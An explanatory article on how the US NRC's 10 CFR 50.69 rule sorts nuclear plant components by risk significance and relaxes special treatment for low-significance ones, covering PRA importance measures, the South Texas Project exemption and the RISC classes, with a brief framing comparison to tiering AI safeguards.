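# Sorting nuclear plant components by safety significance under 10 CFR 50.69, and whether AI safeguards could be tiered the same way

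## Why US nuclear regulation began to sort components by risk

10 CFR 50.69, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, lets the owner of a nuclear power plant sort the plant's components by how much each one matters to the risk of an accident, and then apply lighter quality, testing and qualification requirements to those that matter little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, adopted the rule in November 2004. Its use is voluntary. "Component" here means any structure, system or component (abbreviated SSC in the regulations), from a building down to a relay.

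10 CFR 50.69 is about assurance, meaning the evidence and quality control showing that a component will work when needed. Assurance costs money, and a plant has many components. AI developers similarly have to decide how much evidence they need for each of their safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training, content classifiers and account monitoring. Nuclear regulators started with a simple division of components into two groups, which they had made without calculating how likely any accident was.

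### The safety-related class

US reactor regulation developed around "design-basis events", a set list of accidents and disturbances that designers must show a plant can withstand. Examples include a broken coolant pipe and a strong earthquake. Regulators call this approach deterministic. Engineers assume that the event happens and that a piece of safety equipment also fails, then show that the remaining equipment still protects the public.

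The components that this demonstration depends on are "safety-related", which is a legal class. The definition, as a notice in the Federal Register (1997) set it out, takes in whatever must keep working during and after a design-basis event to secure any of three functions:

- the integrity of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, which is the vessel and piping that hold the hot, pressurized water around the fuel
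- the ability to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down
- the ability to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people outside the plant to serious radiation

A component meets the definition if it has one of these jobs in one of the listed events, regardless of how often the event might occur or how many other components could do the same job.

Regulators did consider probability earlier, when they drew up the list. They left out a rupture of the reactor vessel because they thought it too improbable, as the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) acknowledges. The same document treats the requirement for duplicate safety equipment as another implied judgment about likelihood. But nobody quantified these judgments, and every component in the class had to meet the full set of requirements.

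### What special treatment adds to a pump

Those requirements are called "special treatment". In an advance notice in the Federal Register (2000), the NRC defined them as requirements that go beyond what industry sets for "commercial grade" equipment and give additional confidence that a component can do its job under design-basis conditions. The notice lists extra design considerations, qualification, change control, documentation, reporting, maintenance, testing, surveillance and quality assurance.

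Suppose a manufacturer sells two pumps of the same model, one to a paper mill and one to a nuclear plant for emergency cooling. The mill specifies a flow and a pressure, relies on the maker's ordinary factory checks, and repairs the pump when it wears out. The nuclear plant needs the same flow and pressure, but also a good deal of proof:

- Nuclear quality assurance rules govern design, manufacture and purchasing, with records that an inspector can follow.
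- If an accident would surround the pump's electric motor with heat, steam or radiation, the plant needs evidence that the motor would still run, including after years of aging.
- Seismic rules call for evidence that the pump would work through the earthquake in the plant's design.
- Engineering codes prescribe periodic tests, and further rules require the plant to report certain defects and failures to the NRC.

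The flow rate is a functional requirement, not special treatment, so a regulator can remove the extra proof and still require the pump to deliver the water.

According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the notice that accompanied the final rule, regulators often developed special treatment for cases in which neither routine operation nor a test under design-basis conditions could show that a component was capable. Simple tests had also been less informative than engineers had hoped. Switching a pump on shows that it turns, but not that it can deliver the flow needed in an accident. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose codes the NRC applies to plants, added a pump test at significant flow because its older test ran the pump under hardly any load. The NRC similarly began to require periodic checks that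 motor-operated valves could perform under design-basis conditions, after finding that timing their opening and closing was not enough.

The NRC began the reform without an agreed measurement of how much special treatment improves the reliability of a component such as a pump. During the rulemaking, some commenters cited a large body of data in which commercial and safety-related components failed at comparable rates, while others thought operating experience was a reason not to relax any requirements. The NRC declined to draw broad conclusions from a single study that nobody had submitted for its review.

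### What a risk model calculates

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models a plant's accident sequences and combines the frequencies of events with the probabilities of failures to calculate a total risk. Analysts start with every credible "initiating event" (something that upsets normal operation), including those outside the design-basis list. They estimate how often each one occurs and work out which further failures would have to follow for the reactor core to overheat and be damaged. The NRC's first PRA, the Reactor Safety Study, dates from soon after the agency was created in 1975.

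An invented example shows the arithmetic. The main feedwater pumps normally supply the water that removes a reactor's heat. Suppose this supply fails once every ten years. Two safety-related emergency pumps, A and B, should then start, and either is enough. Each fails on 1 demand in 100. On 1 demand in 1,000, a single cause, such as the same maintenance error on both pumps, disables them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If both pumps are out, operators can use a startup feedpump, which is not safety-related and fails on 1 demand in 50.

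The individual failures in such a model are "basic events", the smallest failures that the model represents: pump A failing to start is one. A combination of basic events that together cause the accident is a "cut set". This sequence has two:

| Cut set | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Main supply lost, pump A fails, pump B fails, startup feedpump fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.0000002 |
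| Main supply lost, common cause disables A and B, startup feedpump fails | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.02 | 0.000002 |

The sum is 2.2 in a million per reactor-year, or about one such accident in 450,000 years of operating a single reactor. An analyst who forgot the common cause and multiplied the separate failure rates would get a figure eleven times too low.

A full PRA contains very many cut sets. Adding up the frequencies of all those that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. Most of the harm to the public would come from those accidents in which radioactive material also escapes the containment building. Analysts therefore calculate a second total, the large early release frequency (LERF), which is the expected number per reactor-year of large releases that happen before people nearby can get to safety. If the containment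 failed early in 1 of every 20 accidents of the kind described above, that sequence would add about 1.1 in ten million to LERF.

Analysts can also use the model to rank components, mainly by two measures. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the fraction of total risk that involves failure of a given component. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which total risk rises if analysts assume the component has failed.

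FV and RAW can disagree sharply. Suppose that pumps A and B and the startup feedpump all draw water from one tank, and that the tank almost never fails. The tank then contributes very little to the plant's present risk, so its FV is low. But if it did fail, none of the pumps would have water, so its RAW is very high. FV identifies components that contribute to risk at their present reliability, while RAW identifies those whose failure would greatly increase it.

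### Where the legal class and the risk model disagree

Once analysts had plant models, they could compare components' risk rankings with their legal classes, and the two did not match. *Options for Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (Travers, 1998), a paper that the NRC's executive director for operations sent to the agency's commissioners, attributes the mismatch to the use of design-basis events as the starting point. These events make up only a small fraction of the accident sequences in a risk assessment, yet the scope of most special treatment is based mainly on them.

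Some safety-related components therefore receive expensive attention but hardly affect risk. A valve may be safety-related only because it has to close after one particular pipe break. If that break is extremely rare and a second valve on the same line could do the same job, every cut set that contains the first valve has a tiny frequency. The first valve is still legally classed as safety-related, however rare the break is and whether or not there is a second valve.

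The opposite error is more worrying because it leaves important equipment without special attention. Travers named gas turbine generators and startup feedpumps as examples of equipment that can matter to risk even though it is outside the safety-related class. In the invented sequence, emergency pumps A and B get the special treatment, but the startup feedpump matters more to risk. It appears in both cut sets, and the accident becomes fifty times as frequent if it is unavailable. Losing pump A makes the accident only about ten times as frequent, because pump B is still available.

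The single-failure assumption explains much of this. An analysis that removes only one safety component at a time never covers the loss of both emergency pumps, which leaves only the ordinary pump. Similarly, a gas turbine generator is all that is left if the power grid and the emergency diesel generators have both failed. PRA covers what happens after such multiple failures and includes common-cause failures.

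The case for reform was that plants were spending effort in the wrong places, not that they were unsafe. Travers reported a general belief that the existing framework provided sufficient safety but in some cases imposed unnecessary burden.

### From the 1995 policy to Option 2

The NRC was slow to bring these models into ordinary regulation. Before 1979 it used probabilistic criteria only in specialized areas, such as the chance of an aircraft crash or a tornado at a proposed site. This changed after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year, when both major investigations recommended wider use of PRA. In early 1991 the agency published NUREG-1150, a study of severe accident risk at five US plants, which it later called a significant turning point. Meanwhile, plant owners examined their reactors for weaknesses under an NRC program, often using PRAs.

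The maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, also dates from 1991 and requires plants to monitor how well their maintenance works. The Commission extended it to equipment outside the safety-related class because poor maintenance of that equipment could shut the reactor down abruptly or disable safety equipment. Under NUMARC 93-01, an industry guideline for the rule, plants used importance measures with numerical cut-offs to identify the risk-significant components within this wide scope. Plants were thus ranking components by risk for maintenance while the older classification still determined which ones needed nuclear-grade quality and qualification.

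In August 1995 the NRC adopted a general policy on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) with four points. First, the agency should increase its use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allow, while complementing the deterministic approach. Second, it should use PRA, including importance measures, to reduce unnecessary conservatism and, where appropriate, to support additional requirements. Third, evaluations should be as realistic as practicable, and the supporting data should be publicly available. Fourth, regulators should account for uncertainty when they use the agency's numerical safety goals to decide on new requirements for existing plants.

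The NRC received 17 letters on the draft. Twelve explicitly supported the basic idea and none objected to the policy, but one commenter thought the draft leaned toward deregulation, and another feared it would add a new layer of regulation to the existing rules.

The statement acknowledges that existing PRAs did not account well for operators doing the wrong thing (as opposed to failing to act), or for the influence of management and organization on human reliability. A few months earlier, the Commission had concluded that the plants' own examinations did not yet provide a complete basis for regulating by risk. For these reasons, the policy kept defense in depth, the use of several independent barriers so that safety does not depend on any one. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which NRC staff wrote to put the policy into practice, says that a change to a plant's licensing basis should be consistent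 with defense in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, raise risk by no more than a small amount, and be monitored.

The underlying regulations were still largely deterministic, and this limited what a plant could gain from a risk ranking. The South Texas Project, the first plant to obtain relief, won approval in 1997 for lighter quality assurance on components of low importance, only to find that environmental, seismic and code requirements still applied to the same parts. Travers offered the commissioners three ways forward in December 1998, in the paper known by its number, SECY-98-300:

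- Option 1 would leave the regulations alone and deal with individual plants through exemptions.
- Option 2 would change which components need special treatment, without changing the plant's design or its list of design-basis accidents.
- Option 3 would rewrite specific technical requirements, possibly including the design-basis accidents themselves.

He recommended starting with Option 2 and studying Option 3. Under Option 2, a component of low safety significance would move to normal industrial treatment, but it would stay in the plant and the owner would still have to expect it to work. Requirements could also increase for important equipment outside the old class.

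The staff estimated that the NRC would need 25 to 50 staff-years over four to eight years, plus $250,000 a year for technical assistance. They expected plants to save 1 to 10 percent of operating and maintenance costs, or $100 million to $1 billion a year across the country. That range was little more than informed judgment, supported mainly by the agreement of senior industry executives. One of them, Harold Ray of Southern California Edison, thought plants could save at least 1 percent over the long term.

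Travers also recommended that the new scheme be voluntary. Many in the industry opposed a mandatory one. To impose it on existing plants, the NRC's own rules would have required the staff to show either that it would substantially increase protection or that the current rules were no longer adequate, and the staff doubted that it could show either. But a voluntary scheme could allow what the paper called "cherry picking". For example, an owner might cut requirements on unimportant parts of the emergency power system and do nothing about an important gas turbine generator. The staff's answer was that any plant joining the scheme should have to accept the added requirements along with the relief.

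The Commission approved Option 2 on June 8, 1999. Its memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999), directed the staff to develop risk-informed definitions of "safety-related" and "important to safety". The staff soon found that redefining terms used throughout the regulations would cause confusion, so they proposed a new section instead, which became 50.69.

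## The South Texas Project exemption

The South Texas Project, two pressurized-water reactors in Matagorda County, Texas, sorted its components by risk before 10 CFR 50.69 existed. In August 2001 the NRC exempted the plant's less important safety-related components from most special treatment. The NRC later described its review of the case as a "proof of concept". When the agency weighed the costs and benefits of 10 CFR 50.69, South Texas was the only plant with real cost figures.

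### The request of 1999

The plant's first attempt needed no exemption, because NRC regulations already let owners vary their quality assurance with a component's importance. *Graded Quality Assurance/Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan for the South Texas Project* (Callan, 1997), a paper from the NRC's executive director for operations to its commissioners, described the plan. Safety-related components of high significance would keep the existing "FULL" controls, and those of low significance would get lighter "BASIC" controls. Important components outside the safety-related class would get "TARGETED" controls on the features that made them important. Callan acknowledged that nobody could realistically calculate how this would change the plant's risk. The plant argued instead that closer monitoring of performance would compensate for the lighter controls.

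The plan, which the NRC approved in November 1997, left the other special treatment rules in place. The plant therefore asked on July 13, 1999, for exemptions from the whole group of rules for components in the lower two of its four risk categories. The review took two years and several revisions of the request.

An exemption from NRC rules requires "special circumstances", which the regulations list. According to the Federal Register notice of the decision, the staff relied on a clause about material circumstances that the agency had not considered when it wrote the rules, in this case the plant's method of sorting components.

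### What the NRC lifted and what it kept

South Texas Project's *Risk-Informed Special Treatment Requirements* (2001), a draft chapter for the plant's safety report, lists the exemptions rule by rule. These are the main ones for safety-related components of low significance:

| Area | What the plant could drop | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 15 of the 18 federal criteria | Design control, control of nonconforming parts, corrective action |
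| Environmental qualification | Qualification files, and the duty to buy qualified replacements | Equipment designed to work in accident conditions |
| Earthquakes | Prescribed tests and types of analysis | Equipment designed to withstand the earthquake |
| Periodic testing under ASME codes | Required tests of individual pumps and valves | Enough data to judge whether they would still work |
| Containment valves | Leak tests, for valves meeting at least one of five conditions | The limit on total measured leakage |

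The plant also no longer had to follow federal defect-reporting rules for these components or monitor each one under the maintenance rule. According to the Federal Register, it could stop ASME code inspections of low-significance components in all three code classes, but could depart from the code's repair and replacement rules only in Classes 2 and 3. Those rules still applied to Class 1, which covers the most critical piping and vessels, including the boundary that holds the reactor coolant.

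The plant would use its normal commercial practices in place of special treatment. For a replacement part, a supplier's catalog data could be enough if the listed performance met the design requirements. Engineers could depart from a supplier's maintenance advice if they had a technical reason, and the draft chapter did not require them to write the reason down. Omitting that record saves paperwork but leaves an inspector with less to check. The NRC found that these practices would give "reasonable confidence" that the equipment could still perform its function if the plant carried them out effectively.

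The NRC's *South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2; Denial of Exemption* (2001) explains why the agency refused to exempt the plant from four of the General Design Criteria, the basic design requirements for reactors. Criteria 2, 4 and 18 cover natural hazards, environmental effects and electric power systems. The plant had read them as requiring tests and inspections, but the NRC read them as design requirements, which the plant had promised to meet anyway. Criterion 1 already ties quality standards to the importance of the safety function, and the plant's revised quality program met it. The agency also refused to let the plant leave its quality program out of its safety report, or make certain changes to the program without approval. The refusals therefore changed little for the plant, which still needed equipment that could survive an earthquake or a steam-filled room.

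Leak testing involved a more substantive judgment. Isolation valves close off the pipes that pass through the containment wall. The NRC's *South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2; Exemption* (2001) allowed the plant to skip the test for a valve of low significance if, for example, its pipe was no more than one inch across, or if it normally stayed shut in a closed, water-filled system. When the plant added up containment leakage, it would count the leakage from these untested valves as zero. The NRC accepted this assumption because it judged that significant leakage during an accident was improbable even without the tests.

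### How the plant ranked its components

The plant used four levels: high, medium, low and non-risk-significant. The first two correspond to high safety significance under the later rule, and the last two to low. If a component was in the plant's PRA, analysts first ranked it by its FV and RAW:

| PRA rank | Criteria |
|---|---|
| High | RAW of 100 or more; or FV of 0.01 or more; or FV of at least 0.005 together with RAW of at least 2 |
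| Medium, with further evaluation | FV below 0.005 and RAW from 10 up to 100 |
| Medium | FV from 0.005 up to 0.01 and RAW below 2; or FV below 0.005 and RAW from 2 up to 10 |
| Low | FV below 0.005 and RAW below 2 |

A valve involved in 0.2 percent of core damage accidents would thus rank medium if its failure tripled the overall frequency of such accidents, and low if its failure raised that frequency by only 50 percent.

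Plant specialists then ranked every component by a second method, whether or not the PRA included it. They identified the functions of each plant system and scored each function on five questions, with these weights:

- Does the function help to control accidents or other disturbances? (5)
- Do the emergency procedures specifically call for it? (5)
- Would its loss directly disable another risk-significant system? (4)
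- Does its loss matter for safety when the reactor is shut down or changing its operating mode? (3)
- Would its loss by itself set off an initiating event? (3)

Each answer ran from 0 to 5, depending on how serious the loss would be and how often the plant needed the function. The maximum weighted total was 100. Up to 20 points meant non-risk-significant, 21 to 40 low, 41 to 70 medium, and above 70 high. A high score on one question could put a function in a higher category than its total did. Suppose a function scores 3 on controlling accidents, 2 on emergency procedures and 0 on the rest. Its total is 25, which is low, but the 15 points from the first question alone raise it to medium.

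A component normally received the same rank as the most important function it supported, but the specialists could rank it lower if other independent equipment could do the same job. Its final rank was the higher of this rank and its PRA rank, so the specialists could raise a PRA ranking but never lower it. A working group proposed the rankings, and an expert panel reviewed and approved them.

The exemption depended much more on engineers' opinions about functions than on calculated risk. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC on technical matters, reported in *South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Requests for Exemption* (2001) that the plant had used PRA importance measures for about 2,400 of the 44,000 components in its safety systems, or roughly 6 percent. The panel had ranked the other 94 percent by the scoring method. Some of the method's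 possible answers had numerical definitions ("regularly" meant more than five times a year), but the plant applied them by collective judgment and experience.

The plant's analysts also checked the combined effect of the downgrades by multiplying the failure rates of the low-ranked components in the PRA by ten. The calculated frequencies of core damage and large early release rose by acceptably small amounts. To justify the factor of ten, the plant cited industry data in which commercial-grade and safety-related components failed at equivalent rates. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that those data covered only normal operating conditions. The calculation also omitted most of the equipment the panel had downgraded, because that equipment was not in the PRA.

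### How many components came out low

South Texas Project's *Status Review of the Exemption from Certain Special Treatment Requirements* (2004), a presentation to the NRC, gives the results for 66,058 components in 68 systems:

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| High safety significance | 3,971 (RISC-1) | 456 (RISC-2) |
| Low safety significance | 13,755 (RISC-3) | 47,876 (RISC-4) |

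About 78 percent of the safety-related components were rated low in safety significance, and just under 1 percent of the non-safety-related components were rated high. The proportions varied widely between systems. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, reports in *10CFR50.69 Implementation Guidance for Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2006) that only 34 percent of safety-related components in the reactor coolant system were rated low, compared with 68 percent in the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies emergency cooling water. In the system that removes heat after shutdown, 20 percent of the non-safety-related components were found to be important.

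The old classification had therefore missed some important equipment, but the plant's plans for that equipment were less definite than its plans for relief. The Advisory Committee understood that the plant would upgrade its RISC-2 components, which then numbered 372, to safety-related "to the extent possible". But according to the plant's own draft chapter, they would remain non-safety-related and get extra controls where an evaluation showed they were needed. In 2004 the plant was still assessing whether to add any of them to its periodic testing program.

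Some components were hard to rank individually. Circuit breakers were difficult because a breaker that fails to open can affect important equipment upstream. The plant withdrew its rankings for instrument cabinets after staff raised concerns about unlabeled components inside them. It also withdrew its rankings for snubbers, which restrain pipes during sudden movement, so that engineers could consider whole stretches of pipe together. Most later changes of category came from revisions to the PRA, not from poor performance. The plant began monitoring components just under the cut-offs, with RAW between 1.8 and 2.0 or FV between 0.004 and 0.005, to anticipate which ones a small revision might move into a different category.

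### Cheaper parts and fewer tests

The price differences could be very large. The NRC published these examples from South Texas:

| Item | Safety-related price | Commercial price |
|---|---|---|
| Two flow guides for a valve in the spent fuel cooling system | $34,000 | $842 |
| One-inch vent or drain valve, each | $2,400 | $500 |
| Flow switch, each | $9,000 | $1,200 |

The commercial flow guides were physically identical to the safety-related ones, which differed only in their nuclear paperwork and would have cost the plant about forty times as much. The plant saved $190,000 on a lot of 100 vent and drain valves. It estimated a lifetime saving of $900,000 on 45 flow switches, only 18 of which were in safety-related positions.

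Savings built up slowly. In 1999 the plant predicted savings of several million dollars a year for its two reactors. By April 2002, three months after it formally began using the exemption, it estimated that lighter preventive maintenance had saved $300,000 in labor and $60,000 in parts. Buyers had to use up the safety-related stock in the warehouse before they could consider commercial replacements. Some suppliers refused to sell commercial versions or charged as much for them as for safety-related ones. The plant was also still working on what it called cultural issues among its engineering, purchasing and maintenance staff.

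Testing also changed gradually. The exemption allowed the plant to take 251 valves and 8 pumps out of the ASME testing program. By March 2004 the plant had begun lengthening the test intervals for several kinds of valve, but had taken no action on the pumps. It had ended the required leak tests at 35 containment penetrations, where pipes pass through the containment wall. Craftsmen could now fix minor faults on RISC-3 equipment without a written work plan, but still had to record the fault and the repair.

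The plant reported no increase in failures from the longer test intervals and no adverse trends in the industrial parts it had installed. These results are encouraging but weak evidence. The plant was assessing itself after only about two years, and extended outages had disrupted nearly half of that time. It had also committed not to replace existing low-ranked components without a good reason, such as failure or obsolescence, so much of the downgraded equipment was still the original nuclear-grade hardware. At the 35 penetrations, the plant had stopped requiring the tests that would reveal a leaking valve. Routine operation also could not show whether a commercial flow switch would survive an earthquake or hot steam.

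### A plant with three trains

South Texas has three trains, or parallel sets of safety equipment, where many plants have two. A third train makes each component less important. In the earlier example with emergency pumps A and B, losing pump A made the accident about ten times as frequent. If there were an identical third pump, and the common cause still disabled all of them on 1 demand in 1,000, losing pump A would raise the frequency by only about 10 percent, because the two other pumps would also have to fail separately. Pump A's RAW would fall from 10 to 1.1, below South Texas's cut-off of 2.

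The plant partly offset this effect by including common-cause failures when it calculated RAW, using a method it later called extremely conservative. EPRI compared its results for two systems with early results from two other plants, Surry and Wolf Creek. It considered the percentages similar despite the extra train and took this as a sign that the panels' rankings were valid. The comparison is weak, however. In the charging system, which adds water to the reactor coolant, the share of safety-related components ranked as significant was 8 percent at one plant and 22 percent at the other. Panels that use similar methods can also make the same mistakes. In addition, South Texas's project manager was vice chairman of the committee that steered the EPRI report.

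The case is good evidence that a plant can sort tens of thousands of components and buy many of them for much less. Other plants may save less, because South Texas was fairly new and had an unusually long list of safety-related equipment. The NRC treated the estimated savings there, several million dollars a year, as an upper limit for other owners. The Advisory Committee supported the exemption and thought highly of the plant's PRA, but it warned that the application might not be an adequate template for other plants because so much depended on the details of each one.

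## What the 2004 rule lifts and what it keeps

10 CFR 50.69 offers any owner of a light-water reactor, the type cooled by ordinary water, relief like that at South Texas. The NRC left out other designs because it had too little experience with them. To get the relief, an owner applies for a license amendment and describes how the plant will sort its components. The NRC approves the method once, and the owner can then use it on one system after another. The old requirements stay in force for each component until the owner has sorted it and documented the reasons.

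### The four classes

The rule keeps the old division between safety-related components and the rest, and adds a second one based on whether a component has a safety-significant function. The NRC defines this as a function whose loss or degradation could do significant harm to defense in depth, safety margin or risk. The two divisions together give four "risk-informed safety classes", or RISC:

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
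|---|---|---|
| High safety significance | RISC-1: a pump that injects water into the reactor at high pressure after a leak | RISC-2: a gas turbine generator that can supply power when the grid and the emergency diesels have failed |
| Low safety significance | RISC-3: a drain valve on the injection system that operators open only for maintenance | RISC-4: the same kind of drain valve on a system with no important safety function |

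At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reliability, & Probabilistic Risk Assessment Subcommittee Meeting* (2004), Stephen Rosen, a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, described drain valves as typical of RISC-3. Such a valve belongs to an important system but does not help it work in an accident. A colleague called these parts "ornaments". If a component has several functions, the most important one determines its class.

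The "low" rating describes each component individually. The NRC acknowledged that RISC-3 components could matter a great deal collectively, so the rule still sets some requirements for them. A plant can tolerate the failure of one RISC-3 valve, but it might not tolerate a bad batch of grease that disabled hundreds of them.

### What the rule lifts

For components in RISC-3 and RISC-4, the owner no longer has to meet these requirements:

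- the nuclear quality assurance program in Appendix B to Part 50 of the regulations
- environmental qualification of electrical equipment
- earthquake tests and prescribed methods of earthquake analysis
- ASME code testing of pumps and valves
- ASME code rules for inspecting, repairing and replacing Class 2 and Class 3 equipment
- the quality and qualification clauses in the electrical standards for reactor protection systems
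- most of the maintenance rule, including its monitoring and performance goals
- reports to the NRC about events that affect only these components, and about defects in them
- leak tests for some of the valves and other penetrations in the containment wall

Most of these requirements applied to safety-related equipment, so RISC-3 components get most of the relief. RISC-4 components get relief mainly from the maintenance rule, and 50.69 adds no new treatment requirements for them.

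The NRC kept some parts of these rules because it considered them design requirements or thought the equipment too important to exempt. Class 1 equipment stays under the code even if the plant ranks it low. Replacement parts in Classes 2 and 3 must still have the required fracture toughness, the property that keeps metal from breaking at a small flaw or an abrupt change of shape. When an industry commenter argued that toughness was not a design issue, the NRC replied that brittle parts could all fail together in an earthquake. One paragraph of the maintenance rule also still applies, so owners must assess the risk before they take equipment out of service for maintenance.

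A low-ranked containment valve can skip its leak test only if it also meets one of four conditions, such as having to be open during an accident to help protect the core. The NRC had some evidence that skipping these tests would add little risk. A 1995 study for the agency found that a containment would typically have to leak about 100 times its permitted rate before the risk rose significantly, because the worst accidents are those in which the containment breaks or the release bypasses it. EPRI had calculated in 1994 that testing such valves every ten years instead of every two would raise one type of plant's risk by less than 0.1 percent. The rule ends the tests for the life of the plant, but the NRC argued that cautious assumptions in EPRI's study made up for the difference. For instance, EPRI had counted a pipe as leaking even if only one of its two valves leaked.

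### What RISC-3 components must still do

The owner must "ensure, with reasonable confidence" that a RISC-3 component can perform its safety-related function under design-basis conditions, including earthquakes and harsh environments, throughout its service life. The owner cannot use the rule to remove the component or reduce what it has to do.

The NRC defined reasonable confidence only by comparison, as somewhat lower than the confidence that special treatment provides. This level suits a component whose individual failure would matter little. The agency attached no probability to either level. The duty is still legally binding because the rule uses the word "ensure".

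Three specific duties support this general one. The owner must periodically inspect and test RISC-3 components to determine whether they will remain able to perform their functions. If a component could not do its job, the owner must correct the problem in a timely manner. If the problem is significant, the owner must also find its cause and keep it from recurring. The treatment must also be consistent with the sorting. If the plant justified the low ranking by assuming a certain failure rate, its maintenance and testing must keep the component near that rate.

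### A motor-operated valve before and after

The safety-related valve described earlier has to close only after one rare pipe break, and a second valve backs it up. Suppose it is a 6-inch gate valve with an electric motor, and the plant puts it in RISC-3.

Before the change, the valve and its operator (the motor and gears that move it) get the same kind of special treatment as the emergency cooling pump, including proof that they would work in hot steam and during an earthquake. Technicians test the valve on the ASME code's schedule and periodically verify that it could close under accident conditions. The plant also tracks the valve's performance under the maintenance rule.

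After the change, the valve must still close against the same pressure, in the same steam and during the same earthquake, but the plant has more choice in how to show this. For the earthquake, its engineers can use any technically defensible method, such as relying on records of how similar valves fared in real earthquakes. If they use only these records, the records must cover loads as severe as those in the plant's design. If the valve has to close during the shaking, the records must also show that similar valves worked during the shaking, not just afterward.

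The motor will also age, and the NRC says a plant that keeps it beyond its design life needs a technical basis for expecting it to work in accident conditions. The agency disagreed with an industry commenter who thought the rule freed RISC-3 electrical equipment from aging requirements.

The plant can choose its own test and interval. Several industry commenters wanted to be able to "exercise" such a valve, which means opening and closing it. The NRC rejected this as insufficient by itself, because exercising does not reveal the wear and aging that could stop the valve from closing in a real accident. A plant might instead use a more demanding test than the old code required and do it less often. Grease degrades faster in a hot steam tunnel, so a valve there may need more frequent maintenance than an identical valve in a cooler room.

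The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69*, which accompanied the rule, gives prices from purchase orders at the Surry plant in Virginia:

| Item | Bought as safety-related | Commercial, then qualified by the plant | Ordinary commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-inch gate valve | $15,000 | $2,600 | $600 |
| Valve operator | $30,000 | $15,000 | $9,900 |
| Both | $45,000 | $17,600 | $10,500 |

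The reclassification appears to save $34,500. But Surry generally bought commercial equipment and qualified it for safety-related use itself, a practice called dedication, so its real saving would be closer to $7,000. The new rule's requirements would reduce the saving by an estimated $50 to $100 per component.

### New duties for RISC-2

A RISC-2 component such as the gas turbine generator keeps all its existing requirements and gains three duties:

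- The owner must check that its maintenance and testing support the performance that the risk model assumes.
- The owner must monitor its performance, including every functional failure and all the time it is unavailable, and adjust the treatment or the sorting if necessary.
- If an event or condition prevented it from performing a safety-significant function, or would have done so, the owner must report this to the NRC.

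The same requirements apply to RISC-1 components, and they matter most when the risk model assumes a component can do something outside its original design. The NRC's example is a relief valve built to release steam. If the model assumes it can also release water, the owner needs evidence that it can.

These duties do not bring RISC-2 equipment under Appendix B, which some in the industry had feared. The NRC also chose not to require suppliers to report defects in RISC-2 parts. It reasoned that no single RISC-2 failure would call for immediate action, and that the risk model's failure rates for this equipment already reflected commercial quality, including defects. An owner who already has good evidence for the generator's assumed failure rate may therefore have little to do beyond monitoring and reporting.

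The duties also partly address Travers's 1998 worry about "cherry picking". An owner can still choose which systems to sort. But a valve in one system often ranks low only because the model assumes a certain performance from equipment in another, and the owner must maintain that performance even if the other system is never sorted. The NRC staff's *Observations on NEI RIP 50 Option 2 Implementation Guidance* (2001) had explained to the industry that using the rule for even one system would mean validating and maintaining all the assumptions behind the sorting.

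### The conditions for using the rule

The plant needs a PRA that covers at least accidents starting inside the plant while the reactor is at full power. Outside experts must have reviewed the PRA against criteria that the NRC endorses. The sorting must also account for earthquakes, other external events and periods when the reactor is shut down, but the plant can use simpler methods for these. A panel of plant specialists then assigns the final class.

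An owner must sort whole systems or structures. This prevents the owner from picking out only its most expensive valves, and it makes the specialists identify everything the system does before deciding that any part of it is unimportant.

The sorting must maintain defense in depth. The NRC was particularly concerned about the containment because the risk measures do not account for its late failure. LERF counts only early releases, so a containment that held for a day and then failed would add nothing to it. The Advisory Committee had asked for attention to late containment failure in March 2002, and NRC staff had encountered the same issue in their South Texas review. A plant must therefore show that moving equipment to RISC-3 does not significantly weaken the containment as a barrier.

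Any increase in risk from the lighter treatment must be small. The NRC took its limits from Regulatory Guide 1.174:

| Plant's present risk per year | Largest increase that counts as small |
|---|---|
| CDF of 1 in 10,000 or less | 1 in 100,000 |
| CDF above 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| LERF of 1 in 100,000 or less | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| LERF above 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

A "small" increase can be a sizable fraction of a safe plant's risk. If a plant's CDF is 3 in 100,000, the limit would allow it to rise to 4 in 100,000, an increase of a third. The limit applies to the total effect of all the systems a plant ever sorts under the rule, so it does not reset with each new system. If a plant's risk may be well above the thresholds in the table, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to reduce it and is likely to reject an application that does not address this.

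The owner must also keep the sorting up to date. At least once every two refueling outages, the owner reviews changes to the plant's equipment and practices, as well as operating experience there and at other sites, and revises the risk model and the classes where necessary. The NRC had proposed a maximum interval of 36 months but changed it after industry comments. Anything that seriously affects safety requires a faster update.

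### The dispute over RISC-3 treatment

The NRC and its critics disagreed most about how much the rule should prescribe for RISC-3. In 2001 the staff thought a few high-level requirements would be enough. They did not plan to review plants' detailed procedures, since careful sorting would ensure that only unimportant equipment got the lighter treatment. The rule the NRC proposed in May 2003 accordingly aimed at "an acceptable, though reduced, level of assurance". Its RISC-3 requirements were less detailed than special treatment but more prescriptive than those in the final rule.

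The proposal drew 26 sets of comments. State commenters and public interest groups thought the requirements too weak to give even reasonable confidence. They pointed to the industry's past problems with substandard parts and the danger that one cause could disable many components. They also wanted the NRC to approve each plant's RISC-3 treatment in advance. Some commenters argued the rule would no longer protect the public adequately.

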